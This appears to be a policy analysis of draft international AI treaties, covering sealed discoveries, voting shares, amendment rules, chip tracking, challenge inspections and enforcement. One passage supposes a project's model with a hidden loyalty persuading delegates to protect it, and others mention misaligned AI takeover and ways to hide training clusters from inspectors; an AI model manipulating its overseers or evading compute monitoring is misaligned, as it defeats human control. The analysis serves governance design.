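Claimants must not profit from secrecy. An operator that sealed a discovery should be unable to sell products based on it, and a government should be unable to use it for weapons or spying. Otherwise claimants could use the procedure to create the monopoly it is meant to prevent. Inspectors could check a company's products for violations but would have much more trouble checking an intelligence agency.

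People outside the process cannot appeal against the sealing of an item they don't know exists, so the registry should publish an index that gives each sealed item's general subject, the type of harm its release might cause and the date the seal expires. The public advocate, a lawyer with access to the files, would argue for release on behalf of those who might benefit.

The registry would also be an attractive target for thieves. For the most dangerous items, it could leave the file in the operator's secure facility and keep only a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file. The fingerprint would later show whether anyone had altered the file, without revealing its contents.

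The presumption of openness should not extend to the weights of models above the charter's danger threshold. Reviewers can work out much of what a formula could do by reading it, but testing a model shows them far less of what it could do. The developer should have to show that releasing those weights is safe, and the panel should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

### Three discoveries

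An attack is least dangerous to share when nobody can carry it out. In December 2026 Claude found a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack is theoretical, and the current standards remain secure against it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026).

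A government might still ask the panel to seal such a discovery, arguing that somebody could build on it. Under the procedure, that argument would not be enough, so the panel should refuse the claim and publish. Publishing now would cause little harm, while waiting would keep the result from the people who check these standards. An early warning is also useful even if the attack is far from practical, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them years later.

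The next discovery is a flaw in cryptography already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December that their researchers had found the weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). If a flaw of this kind let an attacker impersonate any bank's website, immediate publication would help thieves before anybody could respond. The panel should therefore grant a 90-day delay and tell the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and the main cryptographic libraries.

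Made-up figures show how the decision might change. At first, publishing the flaw might cause an extra $20 billion of harm, attackers might have a 10% chance of finding it on their own in the next 90 days, and waiting might cost $2 billion because banks could not protect themselves. Secrecy would prevent an expected $18 billion of harm, so the panel would keep the flaw secret. Nine months later, most systems are safe, publishing would cause only $3 billion of extra harm, and the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own has risen to 60%. Secrecy would now prevent an expected $1.2 billion of harm and still cost $2 billion, so the panel should publish. If criminals started using the flaw before then, the panel should publish a warning at once.

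The panel would have to be careful about whom it told. The NSA once kept a Windows flaw secret for years to use it for spying. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later others used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The panel should therefore tell spy agencies no earlier than other users, and release the fix some weeks before the full details.

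A discovery is most dangerous when nobody can repair the harm it causes. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine that protects against every known strain of flu. To test it, the AI predicts which mutations would let a deadly bird flu spread easily between people. The vaccine could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year, but the list of mutations could help somebody start a pandemic.

Scientists faced a smaller version of this problem in 2011, when two laboratories made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then changed its mind the following year, and the journals published both studies. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the details only to the scientists and officials who needed them.

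Under the procedure, the panel would publish the vaccine and seal the list of mutations for a year at a time. Countries where the virus circulates in poultry would have a strong case on appeal, because their laboratories need to know which mutations to watch for. The registry could offer them a matching service. A laboratory in Vietnam would submit the genetic sequence of a virus from a sick chicken and learn whether it was close to a dangerous one, without seeing the list. Somebody could try to reconstruct the list by submitting thousands of invented sequences, so the service would need to vet its users and limit submissions.

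The seal might have to last for decades, at least until enough people had received the vaccine. Other companies' models could make the same prediction for anyone who asked. To prevent that, those companies would need to know what to block, which would spread the secret to more people. The registry could give them a filter instead of the list, although a skilled engineer might still learn a good deal from what it blocked.

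## Who decides, and how the charter can be changed

Somebody has to appoint and fund the panel that can seal discoveries, the inspectors, the judges and the officials who set training limits. The MIRI draft gives these powers to two governments and the Forethought draft gives them to shareholders, so most countries would have little say under either.

### Two governments and a technical body

Under Article III of the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council sets policy and a budget, which its members fund. It also appoints the Director-General of the treaty's technical agency to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall that person early. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the agency's decisions. Other states might join later, though MIRI expects the Council to consist "initially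 and perhaps ultimately" of these two. Until then, the Council can invite selected governments to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they cannot vote.

Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that fewer governments would have to agree to each change. A rough calculation supports this choice. If each member independently backed a necessary change 90% of the time, both members of a two-member Council would back it 81% of the time, but all ten members of a ten-member Council would do so only 35% of the time. They model the Council on the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but the comparison is loose because that board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority.

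In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change the training thresholds, the size at which chip clusters must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Suppose a laboratory in Toronto finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, and the Director-General lowers the training ban's threshold from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP the same day. A month later, one of the two powers withholds its approval because its companies want to use the method. The old limit returns, although the method is as dangerous as before. The draft leaves unclear whether the Director-General could issue the change again.

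The rules for routine changes have a similar gap. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" new definitions, but under Article XIV it "may change" them, subject to a veto, so it is unclear whether a change takes effect if the Council does nothing.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure, because neither power can relax them alone. This protects the number in the treaty, but a fixed number becomes more permissive as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then after three years of deadlock developers could lawfully train models that would once have needed 27 times the limit. A charter could instead cut the threshold by two-thirds each year unless the Council voted to keep it, so that a deadlock would leave the effective limit roughly unchanged.

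### Votes in proportion to equity

The Forethought draft allocates votes by equity. The United States holds 52%, the other eight founders together hold 15%, and countries in good standing share 10%. Other members can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone.

Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, including choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, refusing a new member, ruling on whether a country is in good standing, and amending the treaty. The draft doesn't specify which equity counts, so it's unclear whether the United States could also make these decisions alone.

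If all equity counts, the United States has 52 of the 66.7 points needed to pass a major decision, so it can block any such decision but needs 14.7 more points to pass one. The other founders have 15, so all nine together would succeed with a third of a point to spare. If one founder dissented, the United States would probably have to find votes elsewhere.

But company shares carry no votes, so the members might well leave them out of the total. If n percentage points of equity carry no votes, the American share of the vote is

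52 / (100 − n),

which reaches two-thirds when n is 22. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. Unsold shares would have the same effect. On the project's first day, before any outsider had invested, the United States might already have its two-thirds, along with the power to refuse the new members whose votes would reduce it.

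The 10% for countries in good standing is also uncertain. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, which suggests that non-members might own shares without votes.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the vote | What the US still needs for a major decision |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points of equity |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 points of equity |
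| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| All except both | 77.6% | Nothing |

Forethought's summary and table of proposals include a safeguard that would solve most of this problem. Under both, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That means six of the nine, so the United States would have to persuade five others, whoever owned the rest of the equity. The treaty text in the appendix omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the vote. The omission looks like an oversight, since Forethought would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. But governments would ratify the treaty text, which might let the United States make major decisions without any other member's agreement.

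The draft also doesn't specify who decides whether a question is major. If members settled that by simple majority, the United States could classify an awkward question as ordinary and then decide it alone.

### How Intelsat shared power

Intelsat, Forethought's model, had two constitutions. Under the first, the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had about 60% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some European members had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement, so that Europe could not block a decision forever. This rule was better drafted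 than a two-thirds requirement, because the United States always needed other countries' votes, however the shares changed. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States got these favourable terms quickly by negotiating with a small group. It kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it expected them to want one vote per state. Congress authorised the project in August 1962. The agreement entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that, in exchange, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect in 1973.

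The permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), reduced American power considerably. No member of the board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. Five or more investors from the same region could share a seat, however little they had invested, though there were only a few such seats. There was also an assembly in which every state had one vote.

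Forethought's draft adopts the weighted voting of Intelsat's 1964 agreement and leaves the permanent terms for later. That worked for Intelsat partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the Europeans reason to wait and the Americans reason to compromise. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to give up votes.

Forethought's draft sets a deadline for permanent terms of five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first, but doesn't specify who appoints the expert committee that would decide when AGI has arrived. Appointing the committee isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably do it alone. Because Forethought's definition of AGI includes physical work, the project might spend years owning a system that outperforms every scientist before the five-year countdown begins. Intelsat's permanent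 agreement took four years from the opening of talks to entry into force. At that pace, the project's members would have to start negotiating within about a year of AGI. The draft provides no fallback if they miss the deadline, and the United States could remove the deadline by amendment if it held two-thirds of the vote.

### The countries and people left out

The nine founders in Forethought's proposal would hold 67% of the equity but have less than a tenth of the world's people. MIRI's proposed Council would represent about 22%, though that figure includes China, whose citizens do not choose their government in competitive elections. Forethought admits that its proposed membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a small group,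 but a weaker one for giving outsiders no route to real influence later.

The draft would give even India, the world's most populous country, little influence. Forethought would give board seats to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If 190 countries with 8 billion people were in good standing, India's free equity would come to about 0.93%. Even if that counted as investment, India would have to buy more shares to get a seat.

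Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have almost no say under either draft. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound without becoming a party, much as it already does for nuclear material. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it buy in later.

The traditional answer to who decides is to give every state an equal vote. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) discusses China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and argues that equal standing in its main assembly would give poorer countries leverage. It also proposes an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and states would have an equal say. But equal votes for states would represent people very unequally, because the less populous half of the world's states has less than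 5% of the world's population. An assembly that let those states outvote the United States and China would probably lose both countries.

A double majority might be easier to accept, both for states that have frontier developers and for all other states. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a vote to tighten existing limits needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose limits on the other. A charter could apply the same rule to its own two groups.

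Guerreschi, in *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, proposes that a constituent assembly write the treaty, modelled on the convention that drafted the United States Constitution. About seven diverse states would start the process, and the United States and China could join only together. Richer, more populous and more powerful states would have more votes until the gaps in literacy and internet access closed. No state could veto the text. Guerreschi cites the International Criminal Court as proof that small states and campaigners can create an important treaty. The court has more than 120 members, but they do not include the United States, China or Russia, and a superintelligence treaty without those three would fail.

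Citizens' assemblies would represent people directly. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2018 two-thirds of Irish voters approved abortion reform after an assembly of 99 citizens recommended it. In France, by contrast, President Macron promised to pass on a citizens' convention's climate proposals "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them.

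A worldwide lottery for 100 seats would pick about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, on average. Such a group could not set a FLOP threshold, but it could reasonably judge how to share benefits or what values an AI should have. Members from countries that punish dissent would need secret ballots. To avoid the French outcome, a charter could require the governing body to vote publicly on each recommendation within a fixed time.

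### Voting on the AI's instructions

AI companies can now rewrite their "model specs", the documents that set out how their models should behave. Forethought's proposal would make the constraints on the model spec a major decision for member countries. A rule that the AI must not be loyal to one country is clearly a constraint. It is less clear whether a rule about what the AI tells a student in Seoul about the islands that South Korea and Japan both claim would be one too. Both countries are founders and would care about the answer, but if it counted as a detail, the United States or the contractor could decide it.

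Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, the board's chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overrule the chairman. A charter could use the same rule to decide what counts as a constraint and what counts as a detail, so that the largest shareholder could not decide this alone.

Members might also fail to agree on any constraints, which would leave developers without approved instructions for training a new model. The safest default would be to keep the last approved version of the constraints and delay any model that needed a new version. A vote to change the constraints doesn't change a model's behaviour until the developer retrains it, so auditors would need to test whether the retraining had worked.

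Delegates would probably ask an AI how to vote. If they asked the project's own model, it would be advising on its own future values, and a persuasive model with a hidden loyalty could influence the vote to protect that loyalty. Delegates should at least have advice from people and from models that other developers trained.

AI developers have already tried involving the public on a small scale. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. But all the participants came from one country, and the researchers still had to choose how to combine and word the principles.

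### Amendment and withdrawal

Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Council sends proposed amendments to every party with an explanation. Other parties can recommend changes, which the Council may ignore. An amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree, so two governments could change the treaty for everyone else. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but Article XIV doesn't require it.

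The Council must also hold a review conference three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years after that. All parties can attend, but the conference cannot change anything. Scher and colleagues suggest that three years between reviews may be too long for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a review every five years, and nobody has ever amended it. Its 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

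Intelsat's permanent agreement required much broader consent. Two-thirds of the states voting in the assembly had to approve an amendment, and then either two-thirds of the parties, holding two-thirds of the investment, or 85% of the parties, regardless of investment, had to ratify it. The amendment then bound every member, including those that had rejected it. The assembly's two-thirds rule survived the sale of the satellite business in 2001. In 2007 the members of Intelsat's successor, ITSO, used it to approve an amendment protecting their shared orbital positions, according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026).

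An Intelsat member that disliked an amendment could leave on three months' notice. Leaving the MIRI treaty would be much harder. A state would have to decide that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests and give twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to remove or permanently disable its large AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues are thinking of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on building bombs. Without a strict rule, a state could leave the AI treaty and immediately start an AI race.

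The withdrawal rule is fair only if the obligations stay close to what each state accepted. Brazil, for example, might join because the treaty lets the technical body exempt medical AI. If the United States and China then abolished the exemption, Brazil would have no vote and could leave only by giving up its data centres. A careful government might refuse to ratify on those terms. Requiring two-thirds of all parties to approve amendments would reduce this risk, while leaving the technical body free to adjust thresholds quickly.

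The rule is also weakest against the two most important members, the United States and China, because nobody could easily force either to remove its chips. Scher and colleagues mention that a stricter treaty could have American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's clusters, or require chips that stop working unless several countries renew the chips' licences. These measures would make withdrawal less attractive, but they would also let one power cripple the other's economy during an unrelated dispute.

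Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Members would also need to know what would happen to a departing country's equity, the data centres on its territory and its part of the encrypted weights.

### Lasting protections and lasting mistakes

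A protection that a simple majority can remove may fail just when people need it, but making a rule impossible to remove may also preserve its mistakes. West Germany's constitution of 1949, written after the Nazis had dismantled democracy largely by legal means, forbids any amendment to its guarantee of human dignity. The United States Constitution used the same device for a terrible purpose, barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves.

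Superintelligence could make a mistake in a charter much harder to correct. People have usually been able to replace a bad constitution, if only by revolution. If a charter's founders trained the AI that ran the police and the army to defend the original text, later generations might have no way to change it. The founders also don't know what world they are writing for. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists possible consequences of AGI that range from "not much" to a takeover by misaligned AI.

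An expiry date forces people to review a rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to demand disarmament in return for renewal. But an expiry date would be dangerous for a ban on superintelligence, because developers could prepare to race on the day the ban ended. Expiry dates are better suited to the powers that the charter gives officials. For example, the power to monitor researchers could end after five years unless members renewed it, while researchers' right to complain continued.

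Another solution is to agree on a short framework treaty first and add detailed protocols later, as Völkerrechtsblog's post recommends. This avoids fixing technical rules too early. But a state can take credit for ratifying the framework and still stay out of any protocol that would require it to give something up.

Drafters can also set different amendment rules for different clauses. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered binds every party without a new ratification, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A charter could require a similar delay for changes to its rights chapter, which would also give delegates time to reconsider a change that an AI had talked them into.

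It seems best to set the difficulty of each change by whether members could reverse a mistake. If they allow a larger training run for a medical model and the tests look bad, they can stop it. But they cannot recall published weights, and they might not be able to restore a ban once somebody had built superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could together lift the ban without any other country's consent, although every country would share the danger. Lifting the ban should require wider consent than any other change, perhaps from both powers and two-thirds of the other parties, in two votes a year apart.

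## How breaches would be found and answered

A state that lacked the votes to lift a ban might break it in secret. The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for catching such a state, and nearly all of it depends on finding computer chips, which inspectors can count.

### Finding the chips

Under Article V, each state has 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared site. A cluster can be chips in one building or chips in several places that work together over a network. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Each state gives the treaty's technical body a register of these chips, with serial numbers where possible, and updates it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so nobody can report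 chips as broken and then repair them somewhere else.

Under Article VI, officials track new chips from the factory onwards. This is probably the easiest part, because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. A factory that officials cannot monitor must stop making AI chips, and sales to non-members are presumed forbidden.

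Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips are doing, both in person and through cameras and power readings. In one promising method, officials could slow the connections between small groups of chips, which would cripple training but leave a chatbot working. Chips that train a model together need very fast connections because they constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that only answer users' questions exchange much less. This method will stop working if researchers find ways to train over slow connections, as several groups are trying to do. Chips that securely reported their own activity would be better, but Scher and colleagues expect those to take another two to five years to develop. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

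Hidden chips are a harder problem. The table below assumes that an H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and that a developer gets half of that in practice. The last two columns come from Scher and colleagues' plan for locating chips.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ban | Deadline for finding it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
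| 10,000 | 2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 8 months | Day 100 | Sales records, black-market investigations, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market investigations, whistleblowers |

The timetable works better for the exact cluster sizes it lists than for the sizes in between. Officials would have until day 100 to find a cluster of 900 chips, which could finish a forbidden run in 26 days. The plan also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although Article V requires states to declare them within 120 days. Many states could be in breach for more than a year without meaning to cheat.

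Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It also notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a determined government might be able to power such a cluster without the public grid. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need only about 1.3 megawatts, which many ordinary factories use.

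Smuggling makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the total were 100,000 and inspectors found 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 chips could still complete a training run large enough to be banned in 23 days.

A cheat could also spread the chips out, for example by putting sixteen H100s in each of sixty rented flats, for about $30 million in total. Each flat would draw around 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers. If the connections between flats caused no delay, the chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 24 days, though in practice it would take longer. The draft forbids this because the chips work together as one cluster, but an inspector who visited one flat would find only a permitted number of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concludes that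 inspections have trouble detecting this kind of training, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that internet providers could also look for the unusual traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it.

### What sixteen chips could do

The sixteen-chip limit only makes sense if a cluster that small is harmless. With the same assumptions, it performs

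16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

It would take about two weeks (1.25 million seconds) to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring starts. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about four years. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

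Few people would wait four years for a model that was out of date when they started. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, after five years the same result would take 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times less, and the cluster could match the four-year run in about six days.

The six-day model would not be a superintelligence, since MIRI chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as a level at which it expected models to be safe. Somebody who kept the improved cluster running for the full four years would be a bigger worry, because the result would match a run of about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with today's algorithms. To keep unmonitored clusters as weak as they are now, officials would have to cut the limit from sixteen chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of one H100. MIRI estimates that most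 consumer PCs are equivalent to between a tenth and a third of an H100, so inspectors would then need to monitor people's home computers.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. Several newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least computation any of them needed to reach a given score on a broad index of abilities. That minimum fell 16-fold a year by the median across scores, and about 60-fold a year with a subjective weighting. The post forecasts roughly 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

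Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of around ten, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

Other work supports the old figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined the cost of running open models at a given level of performance and, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, found that algorithms improved about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a comparable estimate of 3.22 (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) and notes that it is close to the rate for pretraining.

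The rate makes an enormous difference to the treaty:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time for sixteen chips to match the four-year run, two years from now | Years until that run fits under the 10<sup>22</sup> reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1 year | 6.6 |
| 3× | The MIRI draft | 5 months | 4.2 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 weeks | 2.0 |
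| 20× | MIRI's one-year forecast | 4 days | 1.5 |
| 60× | Top of MIRI's measured range | 10 hours | 1.1 |

These rates come from a world without a treaty, and progress might be slower under one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. One is the transformer, which in the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If most progress works like this, a cap on training would also slow algorithmic progress, and a small hidden cluster would gain less than the headline rates suggest. But the paper extrapolates from experiments below 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to runs of 10<sup>23</sup>, which are more than 100,000 times as large.

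Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress. This is less reassuring because the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, and a hidden laboratory could train a model on their answers without inventing anything. An early example of this technique, called distillation, kept 97% of a model's abilities for 3% of the computation. It seems unwise to base a treaty on the threefold figure when a tenfold rate is plausible. At that rate, the treaty would depend on its ban on algorithm research, and Scher admits that verifying the ban is one of the plan's weak points.

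### What inspectors have managed before

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections even though they deeply distrusted each other. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections. Inspectors stationed at the gates of some former missile factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Under the 1991 START treaty, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared data from missile tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency now has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

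Barnett takes START as evidence that rivals might accept the same for AI if they thought the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The precedent is encouraging, but each side in the Cold War counted the other government's large missiles, whereas AI chips fit in a suitcase and mostly belong to companies.

Iraq shows why inspectors have to look beyond declared sites. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme that they had missed. In 1997 the agency's board approved a new model agreement giving inspectors more power to search for undeclared activity.

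Inspectors or governments may find a breach and still be unable to stop it. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea, after analysis and intelligence suggested the country was hiding plutonium. North Korea refused and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew from the treaty.

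### An alleged breach under the MIRI draft

Suppose Canadian analysts notice that an aluminium smelter in Norway has stopped shipping metal but still uses 26 megawatts of electricity, enough to run about 20,000 H100 chips. Under Article XI, Canada notifies Norway, the head of the technical body and the Executive Council. Norway must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. MIRI modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days.

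Five days is quick for diplomacy, but a training run can finish sooner. At half their full speed, 20,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 28 hours, before Norway had to reply. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them nearly four months, so the deadlines give other states a reasonable chance of interrupting this more dangerous run if they notice it early.

Norway replies that a company is using the building for weather forecasting. Canada doesn't believe this and requests a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus. The draft sets no deadline for this decision. Once the Council approves, Norway has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials can watch the site in the meantime and search any people or vehicles that leave. They would probably catch a lorry full of chips, but they could easily miss a copy of the model sent over the internet.

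Both Norway and Canada must approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people ready. No country has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit. If a cluster were hidden in one of 200 plausible buildings in Norway, inspectors who chose twenty at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If intelligence narrowed the list to forty, the chance would be 50%.

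If inspectors find a forbidden training run in Norway, the Council can order more monitoring, make Norway give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The draft has serious omissions, given that enforcement could lead to air strikes. It doesn't say how strong the evidence must be, and it gives Norway no right to a hearing and no court to appeal to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

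If Norway gave up its chips after finishing a training run, it could still keep the model. Training a large model creates many copies of the weights on different machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even if Norway deleted every copy, it could not prove that it had. A model that needed 20,000 chips to train might run on a handful, so inspectors would then have to watch far smaller clusters and check what people used them for.

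Sanctions often work slowly and sometimes fail. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran did not agree to the main limits until 2015. North Korea kept building bombs despite sanctions. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must authorise every transfer of AI chips, so it could act somewhat faster by refusing to let Norway have any more. But Norway could keep using its existing chips for several years before they wore out. If the Council only calls for sanctions, each state is also free to ignore the call, and Norway's main trading partners might do so.

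### When the accused sits on the Council

The procedure breaks down if the suspicious building is in the United States or China, the Council's two members. The Council acts only by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to step aside. China could therefore block an inspection of a Chinese site, a finding that China had broken the treaty, and any call for sanctions against it. The United States could do the same for itself or for its ally Norway.

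The accuser would still have some ways to investigate. Inspectors would already be at declared sites, and the technical body must give both powers everything it learns. Each power may also use its own satellites and spies, and neither may hide evidence from the other's satellites. But if the evidence pointed to an undeclared site, the accuser would have no lawful way to look inside. It could only complain, withdraw from the treaty or use force. The procedure is meant to prevent unnecessary attacks, but it would fail in the dispute where an attack would be most dangerous.

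The earlier version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website avoids this. Its council has five permanent and ten elected members, and a majority can approve an inspection, so an accused member would need allies to stop one. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections even harder to block. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Even so, no state had asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

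Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention exactly would not work for a council of two, since a dispute between the United States and China would leave no neutral member to vote. START had a simpler solution, giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that the other could not refuse. A charter could give both powers the same quota, perhaps twenty a year, and let a panel of other states decide whether a breach had occurred. The powers might resist the panel, but the quota would treat them equally, and both have accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

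Military sites would still be hard to monitor. Article VII allows lighter monitoring of sensitive facilities, and the two powers would probably claim that many of their data centres qualified. Barnett warns that states may refuse to open military data centres at all. Satellite images and records of chip deliveries could reduce the need to go inside, but a rival would probably still suspect violations in buildings that inspectors could not enter.

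### The last resort

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone, member or not, who is building superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A single state may act on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first. Except in emergencies, it must try other measures beforehand, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and stop when the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other parties agree not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

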